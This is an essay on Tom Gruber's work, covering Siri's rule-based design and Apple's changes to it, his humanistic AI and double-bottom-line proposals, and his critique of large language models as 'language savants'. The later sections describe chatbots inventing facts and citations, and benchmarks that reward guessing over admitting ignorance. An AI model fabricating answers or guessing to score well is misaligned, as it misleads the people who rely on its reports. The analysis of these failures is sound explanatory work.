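# Tom Gruber on Siri, conversational assistants and large language models

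## What Siri was designed to do, 2007–2010

Siri is a conversational assistant, which means people can ask it for things in ordinary language, by voice or text. Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber started the company behind it in late 2007, released it as an iPhone app in February 2010 and sold the company to Apple that spring. According to *Intelligent UI*, a page on Gruber's website, Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google released assistants that largely followed the same approach. Since 2022, ChatGPT and other chatbots have made fluent conversation with software common. They work very differently from the Siri that Gruber helped design, because they run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Gruber has publicly assessed these newer systems, and he argues for what he calls humanistic AI, meaning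 AI that makes people more capable and does not compete with them.

Gruber, born in 1959, is an American computer scientist who trained in knowledge representation, which means recording facts in a form that a program can reason with. As a Stanford researcher in 1992, he defined "ontology" in the sense that computer scientists now use, according to Ontolog Forum's *Ontolog Invited Speaker Presentation* (2010). An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Earlier, in 1981, he had begun working on language technology for people who cannot speak because of conditions such as cerebral palsy, and who can often operate only a single switch. *Knowledge-Based Communication Prosthesis* describes his solution, a program with a simple grammar and a store of people and topics, which offered whole words and sentences to complete what the user had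 begun. Relatives and carers could add to its vocabulary. He told Loflin and Agrawal in *The evolution of humanistic AI* that this small autocomplete model dated from 1983, and he published the system as *The Speakeasy Communication Prosthesis System* (1984). At Siri he was both chief technology officer and head of design, while Kittlaus ran the company and Cheyer ran engineering.

Gruber's co-founders, Cheyer and Kittlaus, brought the assistant itself. Cheyer had been chief architect of CALO, a five-year project at the research institute SRI International to build an office assistant that learned from its user. The US Defense Department paid $150 million for the project. Kittlaus, a general manager at Motorola, had seen a simpler SRI prototype for phones. HuffPost reported in 2013 that he failed to persuade Motorola to adopt it and quit in 2007. *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition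 by Apple* (Roush, 2010) describes Gruber as the user experience expert whom the other two recruited to complete the founding team.

### An assistant for a small screen

In Business Age's *Siri creator Tom Gruber on the future of humanistic AI*, Gruber names the Knowledge Navigator, a concept video that Apple made in 1987, as the founders' inspiration. In the video, a professor arranges his day on a tablet with the help of an on-screen assistant, a young man in a bow tie. Weber, a curator at the Computer History Museum, writes in *Secrets of Siri* that the assistant tracks down a colleague by video, searches for information and fends off calls from the professor's mother. Gruber said everybody in Silicon Valley knew the video, so the founders could hardly claim the concept as their own. They thought that by 2007 the pieces needed to build it were finally available.

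The iPhone was one of those pieces, but it also made web services harder to use. The web of the late 2000s offered maps, reviews, bookings and tickets, but a person needed a large screen and ten fingers to use them well. On a phone, every form and page meant more tapping. Norman Winarsky, an SRI executive who sat on Siri's board, told Roush of an estimate that a service lost half its remaining users with each click. *Intelligent UI* describes three burdens on the user, who had to know which service to use, work out how to operate it, and then combine the results from several services by hand. The founders wanted software to do all of this in response to a single request.

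In his interview with Loflin and Agrawal, Gruber describes the core idea as "a conversation, not a command line". A command line is an old text interface in which users must type instructions in exactly the form the computer accepts. Siri was conversational because people could phrase a request in their own way and then build on it. In one demonstration, Gruber asked what was happening nearby at the weekend, followed up with "How about San Francisco?", and got the weekend's events there. The idea did not depend on voice. The team first planned a text-only product and added speech once other companies' recognition software was good enough, and the 2010 app still gave its answers in writing.

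For the many smaller decisions, the team's rule of thumb was to ask what a professional assistant would do, for example when someone is abusive. Gruber told Business Age that the assistant was a good vision to work from because the designers could tell from it what to design. The model was a human helper at the other end of a phone call, who looks things up on several websites and, where possible, completes the purchase. This fairly modest job requires competence at errands, some tact and a good memory for the employer's details, but not encyclopaedic knowledge.

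### The do engine

The founders called Siri a "do engine". A search engine takes keywords and returns a list of pages that the user must read and act on, whereas a do engine was meant to take a request and complete the task. The founders' favorite example was a user muttering "I'm drunk take me home", which Siri treated as a request for a taxi and could send one to the user's location. At its release, the app could draw on 42 web services, HuffPost reported, and could buy tickets, reserve a table or call a cab without the user opening another app.

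Siri was free because the founders wanted millions of users, and the company would earn its money from the transactions users made through it. In a 2009 interview with Vator, Gruber said that each partner had its own contract, usually with an affiliate fee for bringing in a customer. Weber explains that a hotel could afford to pay Siri a much higher commission on a completed booking than it would pay a search company for an advertisement, which might lead to nothing. Gruber named trust as the main obstacle, since the assistant would hold the user's credit card and spend with it. He expected people to allow this for small purchases on the move, such as flowers, tickets or a taxi, and ruled out purchases that need more thought, such as a car.

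The company earned commissions on completed sales, which gave it a reason to finish the errands users wanted done, but also to favour restaurants that paid it. HuffPost raised a version of this worry about assistants in general, asking whether one would steer a heart patient away from a steakhouse that advertised heavily. Siri was independent for too short a time after its release to show which incentive would have had more influence.

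### One restaurant request

A week before the release, Gruber gave a conference keynote, *Big Think Small Screen* (2010), and played a recording of the working app. The recording opened with the request "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office." The app took one or two seconds to respond.

The phone did very little of the processing. It sent the user's speech to a data centre, where software from the speech company Nuance turned it into text. Nuance's software worked with Siri's data about subjects people were likely to mention, so a spoken question about the film *Avatar* was transcribed with "IMAX" correctly capitalised. Users could also type.

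Siri then interpreted the words by looking for the things in the world that they referred to. Cheyer and his colleagues chose this over the traditional method of parsing the sentence, which labels its nouns and verbs and works out how they connect. In "I want to see a thriller", the grammar matters much less than the fact that a thriller is a kind of film. In the restaurant request, "Italian" is a cuisine, "my office" is a place the software can look up for this user, and "romantic" is a quality that diners mention in reviews. *Active input elicitation by intelligent automated assistant*, a patent by Gruber, Cheyer and colleagues (2014), describes how the software chose a subject area from a fixed list of domains. Each domain had its own vocabulary and its own names of people, places and things, and the software rated how well the words of the request matched each one. The method could tolerate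 some speech recognition errors. If "closest coffee shop" was misheard as "closest call Felicia", the word "closest" still suggested a place more than a person.

Gruber used the same knowledge of categories in a feature he called semantic autocomplete, which grew out of his program for people who could not speak. It suggested what a person could ask within the domains the app supported, with examples from the user's own data and history, whereas a search box suggests what other people have often typed. It predicted categories of meaning, such as a place or a restaurant, instead of the strings of letters that ordinary autocomplete predicts. Gruber has described the component behind it as a predictive language model, and told Loflin and Agrawal that his team had the ideas behind today's models but lacked machinery on the same scale.

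Once Siri had identified a request as being about restaurants, it could reason explicitly, using rules and facts that its engineers had written down. Its model specified that a restaurant has an address, a cuisine, a rating and a price range. Siri filled in some of these from the words of the request to produce a structured command: find restaurants, Italian, near this address, with a romantic reputation. Gruber called this the "deep structure" of the sentence, a term he borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky. The app paraphrased the command in rather stilted English to show the user how it had interpreted the request. If the request lacked a detail the task required, the app asked the user for it.

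Siri then called outside services through APIs (application programming interfaces), which are defined ways for one program to request data or actions from another. The model of the domain indicated which services could help with this kind of request, and Siri called them as needed instead of following a fixed list. Gruber spoke of four or five sources for a restaurant search in the 2010 keynote, and of seven or eight API calls in the later interview. HuffPost names eight services for this demonstration: Citysearch, Gayot, Yelp, Yahoo! Local, AllMenus.com, Google Maps, BooRah and OpenTable. The higher figure therefore seems right for the romantic Italian dinner, and simpler requests may well have needed fewer.

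Siri had to merge overlapping replies. Two databases may list one restaurant under slightly different names, or two different restaurants under the same name, so it had to work out which entries matched before it could combine a review from one source with a map from another and table availability from a third. The user saw a single ranked list. La Pastaia was at the top of Gruber's list, close to his office and with reviews that called it romantic. He then asked for a table for two at another restaurant, giving the day and time, and could confirm the reservation with one click.

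### Active Ontologies

The team built all of these abilities in one framework, Active Ontologies, rather than as separate programs. Cheyer had developed the framework at SRI with Didier Guzzoni, later Siri's chief scientist. An ordinary ontology records, for example, that a meeting has a time, a place and a list of people, and another program must do the reasoning. An active ontology also attaches executable rules to each of those concepts. Apple's patent *Method and apparatus for building an intelligent automated assistant*, which goes back to Cheyer and Guzzoni's work before Siri, describes an active ontology as an execution environment laid out like an ontology.

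*Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* (Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer, 2007) showed how this works with an assistant that arranges meetings by instant message and email. The concepts form a tree. Those at the bottom are detectors, each of which detects one kind of information in the incoming words. The topic detector has a rule that the word after "about" is probably the topic. The date detector turns "tomorrow morning" into a calendar date. Each detector passes its result up the tree with a confidence rating, and the "meeting" concept above them combines the results into one command. If there are several possible interpretations, another type of concept selects the one with the highest rating.

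The assistant also uses the tree, which describes the domain, to manage the conversation. If a developer has marked the link between a meeting and its place as mandatory, and the user asks for a meeting with John Doe without giving a place, the assistant asks for one. Each concept also stores the information it has received, so the user can add "tomorrow morning in room 302" in a second message and the assistant attaches it to the same meeting.

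Another active ontology handled the outside services. Each service registered what it could do, and a broker chose among them, so the rest of the program had to specify only the kind of service it needed. The broker could try providers one after another until one succeeded, as when sending a notice that should arrive only once, or call them all together and pool the answers, as in the restaurant search. Developers could add to the system through a visual editor, often without writing code. Guzzoni and colleagues accepted that, in exchange for this convenience, the core reasoning might be less sophisticated than in systems that specialised in it.

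### Inside and outside the modelled domains

This design made Siri dependable in that it took restaurants from a restaurant database and made bookings through a booking service. When it failed, the usual causes were a misheard word or a wrong match, and Siri's paraphrase of the request gave the user a chance to notice. Such failures were common enough for Gruber to joke about them in his keynote. He said that speech recognition and language understanding both went wrong some of the time, and that for all its artificial intelligence Siri was "still just a computer" trying to fit what people said to its models of the world. It is hard to establish how often Siri succeeded in 2010. The best evidence is the founders' own demonstrations and scattered reports from users. One participant in the Ontolog Forum session that February had used the app for several weeks and found that it worked very well.

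Siri could do almost nothing outside its domains. The patent by Gruber and colleagues lists many possible areas, including restaurants, films, events, travel, shopping, reminders and control of the phone itself, but somebody had to model each one. Siri would have had no concept to match a request for help with a legal letter, and no service to call. According to Blersch and Landhäußer in *EASIER*, developers must extend the existing ontologies or build new ones to support a new feature. The founders had hoped that any web service with an API might eventually plug in. Siri used 42 services, whereas Gruber counted more than 1,600 public APIs in January 2010. A visual editor made each addition easier, but the work still grew with every new subject.

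Users also couldn't tell from the interface which requests would work, because it accepted any sentence. To address this, the original app showed a screen of sample questions each time somebody went to ask something, and its semantic autocomplete steered typed requests towards things Siri could do.

The company had 24 people when it released the app on 4 February 2010, for the iPhone 3GS only. Three weeks later Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, phoned Kittlaus and asked to meet the next day. News that Apple had bought the company broke on 28 April.

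## Siri at Apple and what Gruber expected of assistants, 2010–2022

Steve Jobs wanted Siri as a new way to operate the iPhone. Weber reports that Gruber remembers Jobs saying people would no longer have to tap and type all the time. The founders had a larger plan for Siri as a "do engine" connected to services all over the web. The version Apple released with the iPhone 4S in October 2011 served Jobs's purpose much better than theirs.

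### What Apple added and removed

Apple made Siri work in several languages, scaled it to serve millions of people and had it speak its answers aloud. It also connected Siri to about a dozen of the iPhone's own tools, so users could schedule a meeting, reply to an email or check the weather. But Apple cut the links to most of the outside services the 2010 app had used, HuffPost reported in January 2013. Restaurant booking did not return until 2012. Apple also kept Siri exclusive to its own devices, which ended a deal with Verizon to make it a default app on Android phones.

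Industry insiders gave HuffPost practical reasons for the cuts, though these explain a delay better than a change of plan. A small startup could sign up partners quickly, while a contract with Apple involved many lawyers and meetings. Apple also had to adapt Siri to dozens of languages and nearly 100 countries, and seemed to prefer an assistant that was decent for many people to one that was brilliant for a few.

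In Info-Tech Research Group's *Siri Creator*, an interview from about 2025, Cheyer says Apple had agreed to start Siri with about 15 built-in functions and then open it to outside developers, as it had opened the iPhone with the App Store a year after the phone's release. Jobs died the day after Siri's launch, and Apple dropped the idea. Cheyer calls this open marketplace "the whole point of Siri". The evidence for the agreement is his recollection, though it fits what the founders had hoped for before the sale.

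In 2013 the founders recorded an oral history with Weber and John Hollar, then chief executive of the Computer History Museum. Siri was still a new and changing product at Apple, so the founders insisted that the museum not publish the interview without their permission, which they gave more than a decade later. Weber concludes from the interview that they saw Siri as a new kind of interface to the online world, with a business model to match, and that Apple built only part of it. In one clip, Gruber compares systems integration (making separately built components work as one product) to assembling a 747.

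Apple's Siri had fewer outside services than the 2010 app, and it still could not combine some of its functions. By 2014 it could check a user's calendar and book a table through OpenTable, but it could not book a table for the next free evening in the calendar. Steven Levy gave this example in Wired, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Siri's inventors are building a radical new Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Cheyer gave another in Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri*. A user could ask where their sister lived or what the weather was in Boston, but could not ask for the weather where their sister lived, because no programmer had written that combination. Apple's cuts probably did not cause this, since the 2010 app, with its hand-built domains, would also have struggled with many requests that spanned more than one domain.

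### Mild and harsh verdicts

Gruber has been generous about what Apple did with Siri. In his undated interview with Business Age, he says that Siri succeeded on such a scale only because Apple bought it, and that the founders chose Jobs because Apple put the customer first and economic success second. His co-founders left Apple early, Kittlaus in 2011 and Cheyer in 2012, while Gruber ran Siri's Advanced Development group until he retired in July 2018, according to MacRumors' *Last Siri Co-Founder, Tom Gruber, Retires From Apple* (2018). He was no harsher about Apple in the Business Age interview, which he gave after he had left, than he had been as an employee, when one would expect him to be polite.

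Kittlaus was mild too, at least early on. When Fortune (2012) asked him how close Apple had come to his original vision, he replied, "They're just getting going." According to iClarified's *Siri Co-Founders Working On Next-Generation Personal Assistant 'Viv'* (2014), Cheyer was proud of Siri but thought that "in many ways it could have been more", and said he would still have been at Apple if Jobs had lived. By then he and Kittlaus were building Viv, a new assistant meant to write its own code for combining services. In MacRumors' *Siri Co-Founder Suggests Apple is 'Looking for a Level of Perfection They Can't Get' With Assistant* (2018), Norman Winarsky, the former Siri board member, suspected that Apple was seeking a level of perfection it couldn't reach, though he acknowledged that the problems get harder with up to a billion users.

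Babak Hodjat, one of the inventors of Siri's early technology, made the more basic complaint in Business Insider's *A co-creator of the tech behind Siri gives his take* (2025) that Apple had slowed Siri's development by putting aesthetics before functionality. Some early evidence supports this. HuffPost reported that when the investment bank Piper Jaffray tested Siri in December 2012, Siri understood 91% of queries, answered 77% correctly and received a C. People who knew the original app thought even Apple's design had made matters worse. Without the startup's sample questions, users largely had to guess what Siri could do, and Apple's slogan, "Your wish is its command", encouraged them to expect anything.

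### Humanistic AI

Gruber was still at Apple when he presented his general view of AI at the TED conference in Vancouver. In *How AI Can Enhance Our Memory, Work, and Social Lives*, Gruber (2017) defined humanistic AI as artificial intelligence "designed to meet human needs by collaborating and augmenting people". He said the alternative was to use AI to automate what people do and compete with them.

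The idea draws a good deal on the work of Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered the computer mouse at SRI in the 1960s and argued that computers should extend human intellect, not replace it. Gruber did not name him in the talk, but Weber calls both Gruber and Cheyer huge fans of Engelbart's work. The journalist John Markoff, quoted on the web page *About Tom Gruber*, recalls being struck by how close Gruber was to that work when they met in 2008. Cheyer had long discussions with Engelbart in the SRI cafeteria and kept a photograph of him on his desk at Siri.

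Gruber's first example in the talk was Siri. His friend Daniel, who is blind and quadriplegic, used it to manage his email, texts and phone calls without depending on his carers. Gruber once had to wait for him because he was on the phone with a woman he had met online. This is a good example of augmentation, and Apple deserves much of the credit. Daniel relied on Siri's links to the phone's own functions, which Apple had greatly extended, and an app that answered only in writing would have been much less useful to him.

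He then turned to cancer diagnosis. Researchers had trained software to classify images of tissue, and on its own it did slightly worse than a human pathologist. Together, the two reached 99.5% accuracy and eliminated 85% of the errors the pathologist would have made alone, which implies that the pathologist's error rate was about 3%. The combination worked because the software was better at spotting rare cancer cells and the pathologist was better at rejecting false alarms. Gruber acknowledged that the balance of skill was changing every day. If software became better at both tasks, the pathologist would add little, and keeping the partnership would require a reason other than accuracy.

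In his third example, an engineer specifies what a drone frame should achieve, software generates thousands of designs, and the engineer picks the best.

Augmentation and automation are harder to separate than the talk suggests, since Siri automated the work of booking a table. Gruber told Business Age that he was happy to automate work that is dangerous or tedious, or that people have no time for, and that the boundary would move as the technology improved. In his website essay *Humanistic AI*, he writes that the difference lies in how people apply a technology and judge its success. The same face recognition research can let a phone recognise its owner or a street-corner camera identify passers-by.

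The label also attracted suspicion. Kirsten Ostherr quoted Gruber's description of Siri in a June 2018 Washington Post article whose headline called humanism "an empty buzzword" for technology companies. Gruber lists the article on his *Media + Press* page.

### A memory for a whole life

Gruber's most ambitious prediction in the TED talk was that AI would give people an enhanced personal memory. It would include everyone a person had met, how to pronounce their names, their families and the last conversation with them. It would also include everything the person had read or listened to, and the effects of every meal, pill and sleepless night, which could help in managing allergies and chronic disease. He thought it could give people with dementia a life of dignity and connection instead of isolation. He called this enhanced memory inevitable, arguing that AI succeeds where it has comprehensive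 data and can make sense of them, and that people who live much of their lives through phones and computers already produce such data. He would not say when it would come or what form it would take.

Two years later, in *What Can AI Do for Humanity?*, Gruber (2019) explained how it might work. Software would index what a person reads and watches by name, time, place and topic, and by how the items relate to each other. A vague question would then be enough to find something, because the software would search only that person's history, not the whole web. Gruber had once tried to recall a TED talk by a woman with a chicken and a laser. Few people have seen more than one such video, so the software would find Mary Lou Jepsen's talk on imaging from that description.

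The obvious objection is that a record of a whole life would be very valuable to thieves, employers and the police. It would also contain the words and faces of other people who may never have agreed to it. Readers who commented on MacRumors' *Apple AI Expert Says Computers Should Augment Human Capabilities* also worried that life would be harder without forgetting, which they said protects people from sadness.

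Gruber had replied to some of this in the talk itself. He said that a personal memory is private, so its owner should choose what it retains and recalls, and that keeping it very secure is essential. The choice over what to retain is a reasonable answer to readers who want to forget, but he did not say how anyone would achieve the security. He also did not address the other people in the record, and in 2019 he proposed that software should reconstruct a relationship from emails and texts, half of which the other person wrote.

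### AI that competes for attention

After leaving Apple, Gruber started a consultancy, also called Humanistic AI, and his talks became more alarmed. Willamette Week's *The Father of Siri Has Grown Wary of the Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, counted him among a small group of technologists worried about what they had helped create. His concern was social media, and in the 2019 talk, given in Seoul, he called artificial general intelligence a distraction because much narrower AI was already beating people in a contest for their attention.

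His argument is about the objective function, the formula engineers use to score an AI model's performance and which they train the model to maximize. A computer must be able to calculate the score from data, so the formula cannot be "do good", and it is nearly always an approximation of what people want. For the systems that recommend posts and videos, Gruber said, the formula rewarded time on the site, clicks on advertisements and actions that drew in other users. It ignored mental health, critical thinking and public debate. The system was in effect playing a game against its users, with data from billions of people to help it win. Gruber (2020), in *What AI and Big Data Can Do for Humanity*, called such software an "idiot savant", brilliant at manipulating attention but unable to tell true from false.

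Gruber did not think the companies had intended the harm. In 2017 Facebook set out to bring people closer together by suggesting groups, and within six months its software had helped 50% more people join what the company called meaningful communities. But the software also recommended anti-vaccine groups to women who had joined groups for new mothers. Facebook later fixed that particular fault.

Gruber's evidence that recommendations influence what people watch is hard to dispute, because YouTube itself boasted that they drove about 70% of viewing. His evidence of harm to users is weaker. He cited a large study of American teenagers in which depression rose with time spent online, but a correlation cannot show which caused the other. Much of his material came from the Center for Humane Technology, a group he supports that campaigns on the issue.

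### Big Mother and the two bottom lines

Gruber ended the Seoul talk by proposing "Big Mother" as an alternative to George Orwell's Big Brother. It would know people's weaknesses just as well, but use that knowledge to protect them and nudge them towards better health. One of his examples was Mindstrong, a company he advised, whose software looked for signs of mental illness in how people tapped and scrolled on their phones. The software alerted the carers of a woman with bipolar disorder and psychosis, and she was already in hospital when she had a breakdown.

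Big Mother needs about as much surveillance as Big Brother, and Gruber acknowledged that Mindstrong's data resembled what social media companies collect. Whether the system is benign therefore depends on whose purposes it serves. Gruber wanted it to help people do what they themselves wanted to do, such as take their medicine. But even if the intentions are good, people may stop deciding for themselves. The philosopher Evan Selinger told HuffPost in 2013 that assistants could remove occasions for moral reflection, until the "digital servant becomes the digital overlord".

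To get companies to build such systems, Gruber proposed a double bottom line, with companies measuring and rewarding human benefit as well as profit. He wanted engineers to put both into the objective function. In the simplest version, a system would score each possible recommendation as E + wB, where E is the expected engagement, B the expected benefit to the user and w the weight the company gives to benefit. The social media systems he criticised had in effect set w to zero. Any higher value would usually reduce engagement, so someone at the company would have to decide how much to give up.

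B is the hardest part to measure. In Endava's *How can we ethically use data to put AI to good work?*, an undated interview probably from 2021 or 2022, Gruber said there were many ways to measure wellbeing. For example, a games console could track a player's pupils, heart rate and tone of voice for signs of an addictive trance. Those signals may show that a player is absorbed, but people are also absorbed by things they are glad to have done. In his 2020 talk, he admitted that human impact is much harder to measure than clicks. The Facebook case is awkward for him because the company had started with a benefit to people, closer communities, and measured it by counting how many people joined groups. A poor measure of wellbeing could go wrong in the same way.

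The proposal is more convincing for tasks where the user has a definite aim and success soon becomes clear. Gruber judged his program for people who could not speak by how quickly the user and the machine together could express what the user wanted to say. Pathologists can check a diagnosis, and users can check whether a do engine has booked the right table. Mental health and the quality of public debate change over years and for many reasons, so a company could not easily tell how its software had affected them. Gruber's example of a game designed for wellbeing was #SelfCare, made by TRU LUV, another company he advised. As evidence of its success, he cited more than two million downloads, which measure popularity rather than wellbeing.

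## Gruber's "language savant" and the problem of truth, 2023–2024

Within a few months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Gruber was calling chatbots built on large language models "language savants". In *Language Savants*, a short speech to a group of chief executives, Gruber (2023) described them as brilliant with language but unable to tell what is true. He had earlier used nearly the same label, "idiot savant", for the software behind social media feeds.

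### From fluency to distrust

Gruber began with what the models do well. Reading all their training text would take a person a million lifetimes. The models handle more than 100 languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 could pass the law exam on its first attempt. In *Tom Gruber*, an interview on the New Zealand radio show The Mike Hosking Breakfast, he called the technology "omni-purpose" because it could take on almost any task that begins and ends with language.

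But Gruber told the executives that a language savant does not know what it is talking about, what is true or false, or why it says what it does. He called its false output "BS" rather than lies because the system does not know that it is making things up. As software, it can produce BS for anyone, in any quantity.

He feared that this could destroy trust, which he saw as a practical necessity. Buyers in a market have to believe that goods are what the seller claims. A free press is of little use if readers can't distinguish journalism from propaganda. He also listed fair elections, honest government, the work of doctors and lawyers, and even organised religion as depending on trust.

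The argument combines two dangers. A chatbot may mislead someone who asks it an honest question, because it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. People may also use chatbots for fraud, impersonation and propaganda, which seems to have worried Gruber more. This second danger hardly depends on the savant claim, since fraudsters need fluent, cheap and unlimited text, and a model that could distinguish true from false perfectly would supply it at least as well.

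Gruber did not expect bigger models alone to solve the problem. He thought they would become more capable with no end in sight, and that a later generation would come up with more ideas than any human. But they might not be wiser or make decisions that were good for people. Engineers would have to align them with human benefit, "which is an unsolved problem today". This would take research breakthroughs, and society would have to agree on which benefits to pursue and who should get them, a difficulty his double bottom line had also run into.

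He also signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. One concern was that machines would flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth". More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the labs did not pause.

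In a May 2023 interview with ABC, Gruber called the public release of chatbots "a human trial without consent". Microsoft replied that real-world feedback was critical, which is a good reason to run a trial but does not address his complaint about consent.

### How a chatbot picks its next word

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in a huge amount of text and adjusting it after each prediction to make the right word slightly more probable. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, compares the result to a map on which every word has coordinates, but with hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two. "Dog" and "cat" might share the coordinates for being alive and making good pets but differ on the coordinate for the sounds they make.

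To write, the model takes the words so far and computes how probable each possible next word is. After "The dog barks at the", it might rate "cat" and "postman" highly. A randomising component chooses among the likely candidates, the software adds the chosen word to the text, and the process repeats. (The units are often parts of words, called tokens.)

Gruber has described this as advanced autocomplete. His own program for people who could not speak was also a form of autocomplete, but its users already knew what they wanted to say and could reject a wrong suggestion. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually can't recognize a wrong answer that way.

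A made-up example shows how a false answer can come out on top. Suppose a user asks a chatbot with no web access which day a small restaurant, Trattoria Lucia, is closed. The true answer is Tuesday. The training text mentions the restaurant only once, but it includes thousands of pages about restaurants that close on Mondays. After "Trattoria Lucia is closed on", the model might compute these probabilities, which are invented like the restaurant:

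| Continuation | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Monday | 46% |
| Sunday | 27% |
| Tuesday (the true answer) | 12% |
| One of the other four days | 10% |
| An admission that it does not know | 5% |

If the software always picks the most likely continuation, it will answer "Monday" every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will name a wrong day 83% of the time. Either way, the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. "Monday" then becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the next words are "and reopens on", the model will very likely add "Tuesday", which would send the user to the restaurant on the one day it is closed.

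If the Siri of 2010 had found no entry for the restaurant, it could not have answered, and the user would have known that the request had failed. ChatGPT gives no such sign when it fails. In 2023 a lawyer used it to prepare a fluent court brief, then discovered that most of the cases cited in the brief did not exist. Researchers who asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological subject received five references with made-up titles and database numbers that belonged to unrelated papers.

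### The dispute over "bullshit"

Gruber's "BS" is close to bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. For Frankfurt, liars care about the truth because they are trying to hide it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. For this reason, he considered bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". Fisher gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, which may be true, without knowing or caring whether it is.

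A program may not be able to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because software without intentions can't try to deceive anyone. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says the bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but always tries to deceive them about what he is up to.

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that the label fits anyway. They distinguished "hard" bullshit, which requires intent to mislead people about one's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. If ChatGPT has no attitudes, it has no concern for truth, so everything it writes is at least soft bullshit, including the true parts. An April 2026 opinion piece in The Bachelor, Wabash College's student newspaper, similarly argues that language models always make things up and that most of what they make up happens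 to be true.

A columnist replied in KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* that this stretches the word too far. A used car salesman who swears the brake linings are new, without knowing whether they are, could still tell the difference between knowing and making it up. The columnist argues that a language model could not tell the difference, and that only something able to regard the truth can disregard it.

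Fisher has a related objection. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" have not greeted anyone, and if a language model has no intentions, it may not be saying anything either. She therefore proposes a definition that does not require a mind, under which a system bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed as true or false. By this definition, language models can bullshit, but developers can prevent this with suitable guardrails.

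Her evidence is two conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2023 it gave her a cheerful account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond in front of photographers. A month later, given the same prompt, it replied that there was no record of the incident and that she might be misremembering. The conversations give some support to Microsoft's point about feedback after release, but they can't establish what had changed inside ChatGPT or whether the improvement lasted.

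Fisher's definition is the most useful of these for judging Gruber's claim because it turns a question about minds into one about engineering. Gruber called the savant's ignorance of truth an inherent limitation. That may be right about a language model on its own, but a company can put checks between the model and the user.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of these errors. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

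They trace the origin of such errors to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns the patterns of its training text. Their proof links writing answers to a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must then also write badly:

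error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so this term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often valid answers occur. Ordinary pretraining keeps it small. The error rate is therefore at least about twice the misjudgement rate.

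A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have to appear in the training text, preferably several times, for the model to learn them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes.

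Gruber was therefore right that such errors come from how developers build the models and are not an occasional malfunction. But Kalai and colleagues do not blame next-word prediction itself, and point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They also think a finished product could avoid hallucination. A program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program would be much like the original Siri, and about as narrow.

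Developers refine a model after pretraining and could in principle teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

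They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer would then average 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point by answering, so "I don't know" would score better. At 95% confidence, it would average half a point, so it should answer. In 2019, Gruber had made much the same complaint about how social media software was scored.

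Error rates outside the laboratory depend heavily on the task. In *Can we trust the machines?*, an article for IBM, Brodsky cites two studies. A 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, found that nearly half of the answers major AI assistants gave about current events misrepresented facts or contained fabricated citations. Cambridge researchers found factual errors or unsupported claims in almost a third of the scientific abstracts written by large models. Neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots, and both describe models that companies have since replaced. News is a hard test because recent events barely appear in the training text.

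Better models may reduce errors faster than they restore trust. Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM researcher whom Brodsky interviewed, sees an accuracy paradox, in which mistakes get harder to detect as the writing around them gets more polished.

### Common sense and mathematics

Cheyer, who had built Siri's reasoning with Gruber, came to almost the opposite view of language models. In *Siri co-founder*, a May 2025 Freethink interview, he recalls how hard it was to get a computer to understand "Book a four-star restaurant in Boston", because "Book" and "Star" are also the names of American cities and the country has 13 Bostons. Carrying out the request was harder still, because the computer needed common sense about what restaurants are and how people reserve tables. Researchers had spent decades typing in such knowledge by hand, and Cheyer did not see how they could ever finish.

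Gruber at first dismissed chatbots as programs that only predict words, such as "ball" rather than "penguin" after "John hit the". A chatbot could write a love poem without knowing what love means. Using the systems changed his mind. "The holy grail of common-sense reasoning just… fell out," he said. In his view, a model can't predict words accurately in every field without also learning how the things those words describe are related. He gave generative AI an A-plus for knowing things, but not for doing things.

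Gruber formed this impression by playing with chatbots, not by running an experiment, but it went against his own bias. Kalai and colleagues cite firmer evidence for it. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before its later training, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right. Other researchers have found signals inside language models that help predict whether their statements are accurate. A language model therefore often has some information about how likely it is to be right, and it is too strong to say that it has none about what is true or false. Its training and testing do little to reward using that information.

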